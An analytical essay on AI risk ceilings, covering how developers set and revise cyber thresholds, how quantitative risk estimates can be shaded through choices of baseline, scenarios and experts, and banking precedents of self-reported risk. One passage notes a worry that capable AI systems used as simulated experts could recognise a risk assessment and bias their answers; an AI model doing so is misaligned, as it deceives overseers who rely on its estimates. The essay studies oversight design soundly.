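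Companies do not agree on a baseline. Anterola and colleagues examined three leading developers' approaches to cyber thresholds and found that only Google DeepMind's thresholds specify a baseline, which is a world without generative AI. OpenAI's thresholds don't specify one, although its framework makes marginal risk depend on what other actors do. Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that several of the twelve companies they studied measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards collectively over time.

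Even a baseline without AI can be set in different ways. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. A 10% allowance would be $50 billion on the global estimate and under $1.7 billion on the FBI's count. The paper treats the FBI's figure as a lower bound because many victims never report a loss, but a rule of "10% above current cybercrime" would not specify which figure to use.

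The baseline of available tools can also jump. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, anyone could download a model that matched the June frontier on several of AISI's cyber ranges. Another developer whose model was no better than Kimi could then argue that it added almost no risk. That might be true, but the combined risk would still be higher than in October.

### Lines that companies have revised

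A party that sets its own limit can also change it. In version 2.2 of its safety policy, Anthropic listed sophisticated cyberattacks as an ability that could pose serious risks, but had not decided on a threshold or safeguards. Anterola and colleagues document that Anthropic dropped the category in version 3.0, from February 2026, without deciding on either. Anthropic kept testing for the ability, but the policy did not require it to add safeguards, whatever the results.

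Models were getting close to the ability at the time. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, got halfway through AISI's simulated attack on average, and by April Mythos Preview was finishing it in some runs. Anthropic had never set a cyber threshold, so it did not raise an existing one, although the timing looks bad.

Anthropic has described safety as "a collective action problem", because the total risk depends on several developers. Google DeepMind states that its framework will protect society only if other organisations provide similar protection. This is a good reason to want common rules, but it doesn't explain why a developer should drop cyberattacks in particular from its policy.

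OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a system with comparable dangerous abilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The reasoning is that people who want to misuse AI will go to the less careful company, so strict safeguards at OpenAI would inconvenience its customers without preventing much harm.

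How much protection the clause preserves depends mostly on how OpenAI judges overall risk. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards to stop only 70 and still be more protective than the rival, but 30 dangerous requests would get through instead of one. OpenAI would have to decide whether that increase matters when the rival's model is already available, which again depends on the baseline. If every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

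Commitments that depend on what competitors do can also make a company more careful. According to Charbel-Raphael, writing on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's latest policy commits it to match a competitor's risk reduction for highly capable models, and to delay deployment until it does. With a clause like that, the most careful company would raise the standard for any company bound by it.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would use perplexity, the measure Pachocki had suggested, alongside other evaluations, and could loosen as human capabilities and confidence in safety methods grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards, starting with a reliable way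 to track what its model is doing. OpenAI argues that something vastly beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if it were perfectly aligned, and that shared standards would keep careful companies from losing out to faster ones.

The proposal includes both the idea of loosening a limit only after a successful test of safeguards and the quite different idea of loosening it because a company feels more confident. Faisal notes that it doesn't name a first threshold, a timetable, a means of enforcement or anyone to set the limits. Its reference to human capabilities also needs a definition. If "people" means people working with the latest AI tools, every better tool raises human capability and therefore the limit on the next model, so the baseline would move as it does under the 10% rule.

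### Telling learning from retreat

Some revisions are improvements. People who set the first AI thresholds knew little about the systems they were trying to limit. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* worried that red lines set too early could hinder beneficial development. New evidence can also show that a line is too lax. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) argues that monitoring real incidents can provide evidence for identifying, refining and enforcing red lines.

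Frequently revising red lines has drawbacks even when each change has a reason. The American Interest's *Why "Red Lines" Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* argues that governments damaged their credibility by constantly shifting their lines on Iran's nuclear programme. Manheim, in an online comment about AI red lines, compares lines without enforcement to a "do not drink below this" sign at a reservoir that officials move down whenever the water falls.

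Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that few observers could tell adaptation from weakening without a log of the changes and the reasons for them. A stated risk tolerance would help, because anyone could see if it went up.

When a company raises a threshold, the most useful evidence of why is what it wrote before it wanted the change. If its policy already said the threshold could rise once a safeguard had stopped, say, 99.9% of attacks in independent tests, then raising it for that reason looks like learning. If the reason first appears in the same month as a model that would have crossed the old line, the change deserves more suspicion. The company could also publish how its new model would have fared under the old rule.

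The direction of revisions is also informative. If honest corrections were equally likely to tighten or loosen a rule, there would be a 1 in 256 chance of eight loosenings in a row. But a company that began with very cautious thresholds would have honest reasons to loosen most of them, so a one-sided record is a reason to examine the changes, not proof of bad faith.

By these standards, Anthropic's removal of the cyber category does not look like learning about cyber risk, and its own models soon gave it more reason for concern. OpenAI's clause does better on openness because it requires a public acknowledgement, but a rival's carelessness can trigger the clause without new evidence that the ability is less dangerous.

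### Keeping the total under control

A *fixed baseline* prevents developers from using each release to justify the next. A treaty could measure added risk against the tools that were publicly available on a set date. Testers could store open-weight models from that date and give them to the control group in every later study. But participants in a 2030 study will have years of experience with better AI, and the institutions that defend against attacks will have changed as well. As the baseline gets older, the comparison becomes more of an estimate about conditions that no longer exist.

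A fixed baseline also isn't enough if every release gets its own allowance. In the table above, 25 releases still raise the risk to 3.5 times the original level. A *cumulative cap* limits the total. Suppose the cap is 1.5 times the original risk and each release adds 10% to the latest level. Four releases bring the risk to 1.46 times the original, and the fifth would take it to 1.61, so the fifth developer has to wait or reduce the risk.

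Somebody then has to decide who gets the four places. If the places go to whoever comes first, the cap encourages a race. If states divide them up, each will want a larger share. Withdrawing an old model could free room for a new one, but not if the old model's weights are public. A cumulative cap also needs risk estimates that regulators can add together across companies, which are harder to produce than a yes-or-no test for each model.

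Regulators can apply the same idea to testing without estimating risk. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last fully assessed one. Effective compute counts better methods as extra compute. Eight upgrades of 20% each would trigger an assessment, because 1.2^8 is about 4.3. Comparing each model only with its predecessor would miss this gradual change. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning also triggered an assessment.

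*Outside approval of revisions* would let a developer tighten its own limits at any time but require an independent body's consent to loosen them. The old limit would stay in force until the body decided. This removes the developer's power to rewrite a rule just as a model reaches it, but it also causes delay. In the interview study, a former researcher at a frontier laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". An approval body can add judgment to a red line, but governments and companies will then lobby that body.

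None of this deters a party that openly carries on, as Iran did. To deter such a party, other members need responses that are worth carrying out even over a small step. In slides for the research company NSI, Altman (2018) calls a clear declared policy "no panacea" and often favours tripwires, arrangements in which a small advance sets off a response the defender has already committed to.

Schelling gives an example of a limited response. In June 1945 French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against Allied plans, and France said it would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. Instead of sending soldiers, President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The threat succeeded because the French depended on those supplies. An AI treaty could similarly commit its members to reduce chip sales or cloud access by a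 set amount after each confirmed breach, without negotiating each time. These cuts would put little pressure on a state that makes its own chips.

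## How a risk estimate is built and where favourable choices enter

A breach of an AI risk ceiling shows up only in an estimate. Inspectors could confirm each of Iran's enrichment steps by measurement, but nobody can measure whether an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. Analysts make many choices to produce the estimate, and most of these choices have more than one defensible option. A developer who wants a low figure can pick the option that lowers it each time without stating anything false.

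For one kind of misuse, the basic formula is:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Analysts estimate the harm with and without the AI system, and subtract to find the harm the system adds. They then adjust for safeguards and add up the harm from different kinds of misuse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method for doing this, which draws on nuclear safety and finance. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to cyberattacks.

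### Choosing scenarios and splitting them into stages

Murray and colleagues define a cyber scenario by who attacks, whom they attack and how. Their example lists give 560 combinations, which is far too many to model. They keep those that are plausible, common in past records or likely to benefit most from AI, and add a few new kinds of attack. The companion paper models nine scenarios.

A risk estimate includes only the harm from scenarios that analysts model. Suppose ten scenarios would each add $150 million of harm a year, or $1.5 billion together. Analysts who model only six of them report $0.9 billion and stay under a $1 billion ceiling. Analysts often have good reasons to leave a scenario out. Hobbyist hackers, for example, rarely attack well-guarded military targets. But past records contain few attacks that only AI makes practical, so a developer who insists on historical evidence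 will exclude many of the scenarios that matter most.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these methods. It concludes that many current estimates may in effect be lower bounds, because the chosen scenarios cover only part of the risk. It also concludes that nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough. A lower bound can help a company find its biggest problems, but it cannot show that total risk is below a ceiling.

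Analysts then split each scenario into stages and multiply the chances of getting through them. Smaller stages are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark, but every added stage with a chance below 100% lowers the product. Suppose experts give a group a 50% chance of breaking into a network. If analysts split the break-in into six steps and the experts give each step a generous 80%, the product is only 26%. Murray and colleagues therefore advise leaving out steps that the attack doesn't strictly need, and steps that would fail for a reason already counted.

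Leaving out alternative routes also lowers the risk estimate. If attackers can get past a stage by either of two independent routes, each with a 30% chance of success, their overall chance is 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). An analyst who models only one route would estimate 30%.

The assumption of independence is harder to spot. Suppose an attack has four stages and attackers get through each one half the time on average. Multiplying these rates gives a 6% chance of completing all four. Now suppose half the attackers are skilled and get through each stage 90% of the time, while the other half get through 10% of the time. The average at each stage is still 50%, but the chance of completing the attack is 33%, because the skilled attackers tend to succeed at every stage.

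AI tends to make this worse, since a system that is good at one stage of an attack is usually good at the others. Jackson and colleagues found that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. Modelling the links between parameters is laborious, because five parameters form 10 possible pairs and ten parameters form 45. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists tools for doing so, including Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one event depends on others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends these networks for setting cyber limits. The networks would remove the assumption of independence, but they add parameters that a developer can also shade.

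A simpler remedy is to ask experts to estimate what share of the attackers who completed every earlier stage will also complete the next one. Multiplying their answers then introduces no error of its own.

### Getting numbers from experts

Records of harm from AI are scarce, so experts supply many of the inputs. Murray and colleagues show them a benchmark task and ask, for instance, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if this were the hardest task its AI system could solve. The experts answer separately, then discuss and revise their answers. Each gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies within that range.

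In this procedure, an AI system "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. A system that succeeds eight times out of ten counts as unable to solve it, even though an attacker who can retry would find it very useful. Any weakness in the benchmark test carries over into the risk estimate. If a developer tests with a small computing budget, the experts will be assessing a weaker system than the one attackers get.

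The choice of experts matters even more. Nine cybersecurity specialists sat on the companion paper's panel on how much AI helps attackers, and a single expert reviewed each baseline model. The panel considered only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human checked the answers for implausible values.

This research project had no ceiling to meet, but a developer facing one would have a reason to choose a favourable panel, and outside reviewers may not prevent that. Ziosi and colleagues cite research showing that in many "external" assessments of AI, the developer picks and pays the assessor, defines the scope and may be able to block publication of a bad result.

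Even with an honestly chosen panel, analysts can choose how to combine the answers. Suppose three experts put a probability at 1% and a fourth puts it at 30%. The median is 1% and the average is 8.25%. Someone can argue that the fourth expert is an outlier, or is the only one who knows the latest systems.

Analysts face a similar choice when they summarise the final result. Estimates of harm often have a long upper tail, because most years are mild and a few are terrible. Suppose a risk model gives a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) for annual harm, with a median of $0.5 billion and a 90% range from $0.05 billion to $5 billion. A developer who reports the median stays under a $1 billion ceiling. But the mean, which is the expected harm, is $1.33 billion, and there is a 31% chance that harm in a given year will exceed $1 billion.

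Touzet and colleagues warn that a recent, widely reported failure may also lead experts to overestimate the chance of another. A developer can correctly cite this bias whenever it wants to discount a high estimate.

### A cyber estimate worked through

Anterola and colleagues, whose cyber trigger uses AISI's simulated attack, also built a model of expected harm in July 2026. It estimates how much cybercrime an AI system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public service. They chose most of the inputs themselves as illustrative starting points and warn against using the figures for release decisions. The model is useful here because they published every input, so anyone can change one and see how the estimate changes.

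They divide the estimated $500 billion yearly cost of cybercrime among ten kinds of attack and assume that AI leads to some extra attempts of each kind.

| Kind of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 20 million | 15% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
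| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller firms | 500,000 | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large firms | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft, large firms | 25,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four rarer, more advanced kinds | about 3,300 | 2–5% | 0.1–1% | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
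| Total | | | | | $67.9 billion |

In the phishing row, 20% of 80 million is 16 million extra attempts. At a 12% success rate, 1.92 million of them succeed. Each success causes $10,000 of harm, for a total of $19.2 billion.

Safeguards reduce the total by reducing *exposure*, the share of this harm that remains possible under a given form of release. Full public access counts as 100%. Anterola and colleagues compare the resulting total with a reference level of $1 billion a year. To bring the total down from $67.9 billion to that level, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9).

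If a developer estimates that its safeguards leave exposure at 3%, added harm is about $2 billion a year and the system fails. But the $500 billion baseline is an estimate with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every figure in the risk model scales with it.

| Assumed exposure | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (public access) | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
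| 3% | $0.4 billion | $2.0 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 1% | $0.14 billion | $0.68 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Highest exposure that passes | 7.4% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

With the low baseline, the same system with the same safeguards adds about $0.4 billion and passes. The developer has only taken the low end of a published range, and could call that a cautious reading of the evidence on cybercrime.

A low baseline favours the developer here because Anterola and colleagues calculate AI's contribution as a fraction of existing crime. But in a study that compares people using a new AI system with a control group, the developer would prefer a high baseline, because a control group that already has good tools does better and makes the new system seem to add less. An auditor therefore has to check how a risk model uses its baseline before deciding whether a choice favours the developer.

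Exposure is even less certain than the baseline. Anterola and colleagues calculate it by multiplying four factors: how many attackers get access, how much of the system's ability remains after safeguards, how intensively attackers can use it and how often monitoring misses them. They then add a term for leakage, such as theft of the model. Suppose 10% of attackers get access and the other three factors are 50% each. The product is 1.25%, and the system passes under the central baseline. If leakage adds 2 percentage points, exposure is 3.25% and the system fails. A developer that trusts its own security can set leakage at zero, and outsiders will have little evidence to dispute that figure.

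Anterola and colleagues also consider a "trusted access" service, which checks customers' identities. They assume exposure of 0.1% for the least skilled attackers, rising to 9% for state hackers, who can more easily pose as legitimate customers. On these assumptions, the added harm is $0.32 billion a year, well below the reference level. But if the real exposures were a little more than three times as high, the added harm would exceed $1 billion. Nobody has measured these percentages, so Anterola and colleagues present them as targets for an audit.

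The success rate for attacks on large firms can also come from two sources. The 60% in the table is Mythos Preview's success rate on AISI's simulated network. Multiplying expert estimates for each stage of a similar attack gives 8.4%, about a seventh of that. Anterola and colleagues report both figures but do not resolve the discrepancy. Using the lower one would cut the added harm from attacks on large firms from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion, and the total to about $52 billion. Neither figure is clearly right, since a simulated network is not a real company and the stage estimates come from a ransomware scenario with different bottlenecks.

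Some of the published choices raise the estimate and others lower it. The calculation leaves out any help AI gives defenders. If better defences prevented 75% of the added harm from the first four kinds of attack in the table, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. But the calculation also applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts. If existing criminals used the AI system too and achieved the same rates, the first six kinds of attack would cause another $96.5 billion of harm, bringing the total to about $164 billion.

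Counting a system's defensive benefits against its harms could become a popular way to lower a risk estimate. Ziosi and colleagues note that established risk management sometimes accepts a risk if risk falls by at least as much elsewhere. A developer could argue that its system prevents more cybercrime than it causes, which might be true. But the developer would be estimating the benefit as well as the harm, and the people the system protects may not be the people it harms.

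The $1 billion reference level is also open to interpretation. California's SB 53 uses that figure for damage from a single incident, while the risk model adds up the damage from a year of mostly small crimes. Nearly three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from the first four kinds of attack, where each success costs between $10,000 and $550,000. A developer that applied the limit to each incident separately could report that none of those attacks came close to $1 billion.

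Anterola and colleagues make a strong claim only about public access, where added harm exceeds the $1 billion limit across the whole range of baselines. Their estimate of $67.9 billion is so far above the limit that the conclusion holds under several changes to the inputs. But a series of small changes can remove nearly all of that margin, because six of the factors are multiplied together: the number of existing attempts, the share of extra attempts, the success rate, the harm per success, the share of attackers with access and the share that monitoring misses. Halving each factor, a modest disagreement about any one of them, lowers the estimate 64-fold (2^6) to $1.06 billion, just above the limit.

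Honest errors of a factor of two on each input would rarely produce a 64-fold reduction, because every error would have to favour the developer. If the errors went in random directions, they would partly cancel, and the total would typically be wrong by a factor of about 5.5.

### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

An estimate can be far too low even if nobody has shaded an input. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the condition that its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

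P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A safety report usually gives only P(X given A). The last two terms cover the possibility that the analysts used a wrong theory, left something important out of their model or made an arithmetic mistake.

Suppose a developer calculates that its system has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe. A regulator thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument behind this figure has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives 1 in 100,000, and the regulator's estimate of the total risk cannot be lower than that, however small the developer's figure is. Even if nobody can find a flaw in the argument, the regulator should put the risk at least 100 times higher than the developer does.

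This is a serious problem for very strict ceilings. If the limit is one in a million, no single argument of this quality can show that a system complies. It matters much less for ceilings on common harms, since adding 1 in 100,000 to a risk of 1 in 10 changes almost nothing.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. A sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. These comparisons are crude, but AI risk models are based on much less data than most medical research.

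Their main test case is the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, but they also examine an older particle accelerator in New York State, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Physicists calculated that the older machine had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of destroying the Earth by creating an exotic form of matter. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, vastly larger than the risk the physicists reported.

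The argument did turn out to be flawed. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. Two researchers pointed this out and corrected for it after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected bound was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. So the flaw meant that the original figure deserved less confidence, but it did not show that the danger was real.

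Later claims were more extreme. In a talk described in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had helped analyse the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. The chance that the argument behind such a figure contains an error is many orders of magnitude larger.

When the calculated risk is almost zero, doubt about the argument behind it pushes the estimate up, because nearly every other value is higher. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, such doubt could just as well lower the estimate.

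Requiring developers to include the extra terms would make their estimates more realistic but would also give them two more numbers to shade. A developer could put both the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one at 1 in 10,000, and the floor would drop to 1 in 100 million. Ord and colleagues concede that the second number is especially hard to estimate. A treaty would therefore do better to set a minimum for both numbers than to let each developer choose.

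### How far experts disagree

Experts give very different estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 subject experts and 89 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting shorter-term events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth of that. The participants spent months discussing the question and had incentives to persuade one another, but their views barely converged.

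If a ceiling allowed a 1% risk, a panel of these AI experts would find a breach and a panel of the superforecasters would not. Either panel would be a reasonable choice. The experts know more about AI, though people who expect it to be dangerous may also be more likely to study it. The superforecasters have better forecasting records, but those records cover questions that resolve within a few years.

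A late 2023 survey of AI researchers found widely varying estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years. The median was 5% and the mean was about 14%. A developer could cite whichever figure suited it and call it the view of AI researchers. The survey also predates the AI systems of 2026.

Some of the disagreement over risk estimates is about what they cover. The philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from "unaligned AI" over the next century at about 1 in 10. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an online essay, says it is unclear whether this includes a slow handover of power to AI or deliberate misuse. Two people can give the same percentage while worrying about different events. Another essay, *Critical Review of The Precipice*, argues that the risk is far lower than Ord thinks.

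These estimates cover all AI over many decades, whereas a ceiling would probably apply to one system over a year or so. Jackson and colleagues note that groups of experts disagree on these narrower questions too. Experts might still agree more on them than on the broader ones, because they could look at test results for the system itself.

Events are also unlikely to show soon whether an estimate is accurate. Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, and the purpose of a ceiling is to prevent such catastrophes. Researchers can check some parts of an estimate, for example by testing how much an AI system helps novice hackers. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction of ten times more cyber damage would soon look wrong if losses stayed flat. For rare disasters, though, many years would probably pass without one whether the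 estimate was accurate or 64 times too low.

### Narrowing the room for choice

A regulator could prescribe the inputs that developers have the most freedom to choose. If a rule fixed existing cybercrime at $500 billion a year, the system with 3% exposure would fail, and its developer could not pass by switching to the low baseline. The rule could also list scenarios that every developer must model. But one wrong official figure would distort every estimate in the same direction. Governments negotiating a treaty would also bargain over the baseline, much as they would over the ceiling, because they would know that it decides which systems pass.

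In independent elicitation, someone other than the developer chooses the experts. Ziosi and colleagues describe proposals for regulators to keep a list of assessors and rotate them, for companies to pay into a common fund, and for assessors to have a legal right to publish critical findings. Jackson and colleagues add that an organisation that helps build a risk estimate should not also audit it. But few people understand both AI and a field such as bank security, and many of them work or have worked for AI companies.

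Language models could fill some of the gap cheaply, and early research found that their estimates can correlate well with those of human experts. However, their answers depend on how the prompt is worded, so a developer could try different prompts until it got a low number. The model giving the estimates might also come from the same family as the one being assessed. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable systems could recognise that they are being used in a risk assessment and bias their answers.

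Murray and colleagues tested a human reviewer by sending a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified and supported with false reasons. The expert objected to all three. A regulator could do the same to find out whether reviewers are actually reading the estimates. But the test involved only one person, and an expert who notices an invented figure might still accept one that is half their own best guess.

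Rules could also require developers to log every assumption, with the evidence for it and their confidence in it. Workshop participants wanted this mainly so that analysts would know what to update when a new AI system or a new kind of attack appeared. Requiring developers to log rejected versions of the risk model as well would help against gaming, because a developer would find it hard to explain why it made five versions and submitted the one with the lowest estimate. Some entries would be too sensitive to publish, so participants suggested giving trusted technical bodies the details and the public a summary.

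Using several risk models reduces the chance that one mistake decides the result. Ord and colleagues reason that if two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 100 when the arguments fail, the floor on the risk estimate drops from 1 in 100,000 with one argument to 1 in 100 million with two. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used this approach, with three arguments that would all have to fail. In AI, however, most risk models use the same few benchmarks and the same small group of experts, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If developers choose which models count, they can also include several optimistic ones.

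Jackson and colleagues value disagreement between models because it reveals which assumptions matter most. They cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which compares models that many groups have built independently, as a possible template for an international body. But workshop participants warned that governments have pressed the panel towards conservative estimates, and would have strong commercial and military reasons to do the same with AI.

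A ceiling could instead apply to an upper-bound figure. In the lognormal example, the median was $0.5 billion and the mean $1.33 billion, but there was a 5% chance of more than $5 billion. If the developer had to keep that $5 billion figure below $1 billion, it would need to reduce the risk fivefold or find evidence that narrows the range. Uncertainty would count against the developer, giving it a reason to do more research but also to claim more certainty than it has, and experts are often overconfident already. An upper bound covers only the scenarios in the risk model, so it also needs a prescribed list of scenarios.

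Such a rule would block some safe systems. Jackson and colleagues think this caution may be appropriate for enforcing limits, while lower bounds and rough estimates may be enough for deciding which safeguards to improve first. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already requires a safety margin that accounts for weak tests, later improvements in the AI system and safeguards that fail. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave the margin out.

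## What happened when the regulated party made the estimate

Nobody has yet held an AI developer to a numeric risk ceiling, so nobody knows how far developers would shade their estimates to stay under one. Banks and space agencies have more experience with estimating their own risks. Since the late 1990s, large banks have used their own models to work out how much money they must hold against losses. In the 1960s, space agencies agreed to keep the chance of contaminating Mars below a fixed number, and they calculated that chance themselves. NASA also estimated how often its space shuttle would fail, and that estimate can be compared with the record of the shuttle's 135 flights.

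### JPMorgan's new model

In 2012 the Chief Investment Office of JPMorgan Chase, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives (contracts whose value depends on whether companies default). The bank capped the office's value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of trading days, such as one in 100. In January 2012 the office's VaR rose above its limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit.

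According to a US Senate subcommittee's 2013 account, the bank then temporarily raised its overall limit. At the end of the month the office adopted a new VaR model, which cut the figure from $132 million to $66 million. That put the office back under its own $95 million limit, although the traders had not reduced their risk. By the end of March they had roughly tripled the portfolio's face value, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

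The problem came to light only because the losses became known. In April JPMorgan reported that the office's VaR had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. In May, with losses growing, it went back to the old model and restated the average as $129 million. The bank's review found that staff had run the new model on spreadsheets, copying in data by hand. One formula mistakenly divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so this mistake alone would roughly halve the volatility the model used.

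It's hard to say how much of this was gaming. Staff had been working on a replacement since 2011 and thought the old model overstated the risk. Nobody has shown that the spreadsheet mistake was deliberate. But the office wanted the new model partly because it would lower the VaR, and the bank's reviewers approved it in a hurry while the office was over its limit. If the mistake had doubled the figure instead, someone would probably have looked for it right away. A party can end up with a shaded estimate just by checking unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones.

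The office also had risk limits other than VaR, and in total it exceeded its limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Managers mostly responded by raising limits or questioning the measures, so having several measures did not help much.

### Trading losses that exceeded the forecast

JPMorgan's case involves a single office. Researchers have tested whether banks in general shade their estimates by comparing many banks' estimates with later losses or with other banks' estimates of the same risk.

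Banks have a financial reason to report low risk. Regulators require them to fund part of their assets with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Riskier assets require more capital, and capital is expensive. The rules come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards most countries write into law.

For trading risk, the Basel rules of the 2000s let a bank calculate its own ten-day VaR and required it to hold at least three times that amount in capital. Banks usually calculated the ten-day VaR by multiplying the one-day VaR by the square root of ten. At the minimum multiple of three, a one-day VaR of $100 million required about $950 million of capital, and halving the estimate cut the requirement by about $475 million.

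Regulators did check the estimates afterwards. A day when losses exceed the VaR is an "exception", and a 99% VaR should produce about one exception in 100 trading days. A bank with more than four exceptions in a year had to use a higher multiplier, which rose to four at ten exceptions. But the penalty came later, and only if markets moved against the bank. A bank short of capital could understate its risk to save money now and hope its finances had improved by the time anyone noticed.

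Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations of VaR figures and exceptions from 16 large commercial banks in the US, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter over the whole period, slightly fewer than the 0.63 expected if VaR were estimated accurately and reported honestly. A regulator who checked only this average would have found nothing wrong. But the average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and about 1.5 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

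The number of exceptions also depended on how much capital a bank had. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, an increase more than twice the overall average. Taking more risk does not explain this by itself, because a riskier portfolio should have a higher VaR, and its losses should still exceed that VaR on one day in 100.

The main rival explanation is that some banks had poor models. In a crisis, such a bank would lose money, which would reduce its capital, and it would keep underestimating its losses. Begley and colleagues allow for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter, but their results could still be misleading if a bank's model got worse just as the bank got weaker.

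They therefore looked at the penalty threshold. A bank with four exceptions in the past year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank with five has already incurred many of the costs. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. This fits with gaming, since a bank's modelling skill should not suddenly change between four and five exceptions. The evidence isn't decisive, because exceptions tend to cluster and the banks above the threshold had already had more of them. But the link with capital held up in a separate test that controlled for earlier exceptions.

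The banks may have done this without saying anything false. When their capital was low, their reported VaR responded less to recent market volatility, which suggests they used their freedom to choose volatility assumptions. Other researchers found a similar pattern in data on trading models that they collected by hand. Banks with less capital tended to choose less conservative methods, and banks with a softer simulation method reported lower risk even though their actual risk was higher.

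### Defaults and the banks' predictions

Since 2007, banks with approved models have also been able to estimate the risk of their loans. The most important input is the chance that a borrower will default within the next year. This estimate should not depend on which bank makes it, because when a borrower defaults on one loan, lenders can usually declare it in default on all the others.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the slow introduction of this system in Germany as a natural experiment. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 chose to use their own models. Regulators approved the models one portfolio at a time over several years, so each of these banks had some loans whose estimates determined its capital and others whose estimates did not yet count. The same company could have a loan of the first kind from one bank and a loan of the second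 kind from another.

Banks estimated a 22% to 29% lower chance of default for the same company in the same year when the estimate affected how much capital they had to hold. The lower estimates reduced the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. Yet the banks charged similar or higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their loan officers knew the loans were no safer.

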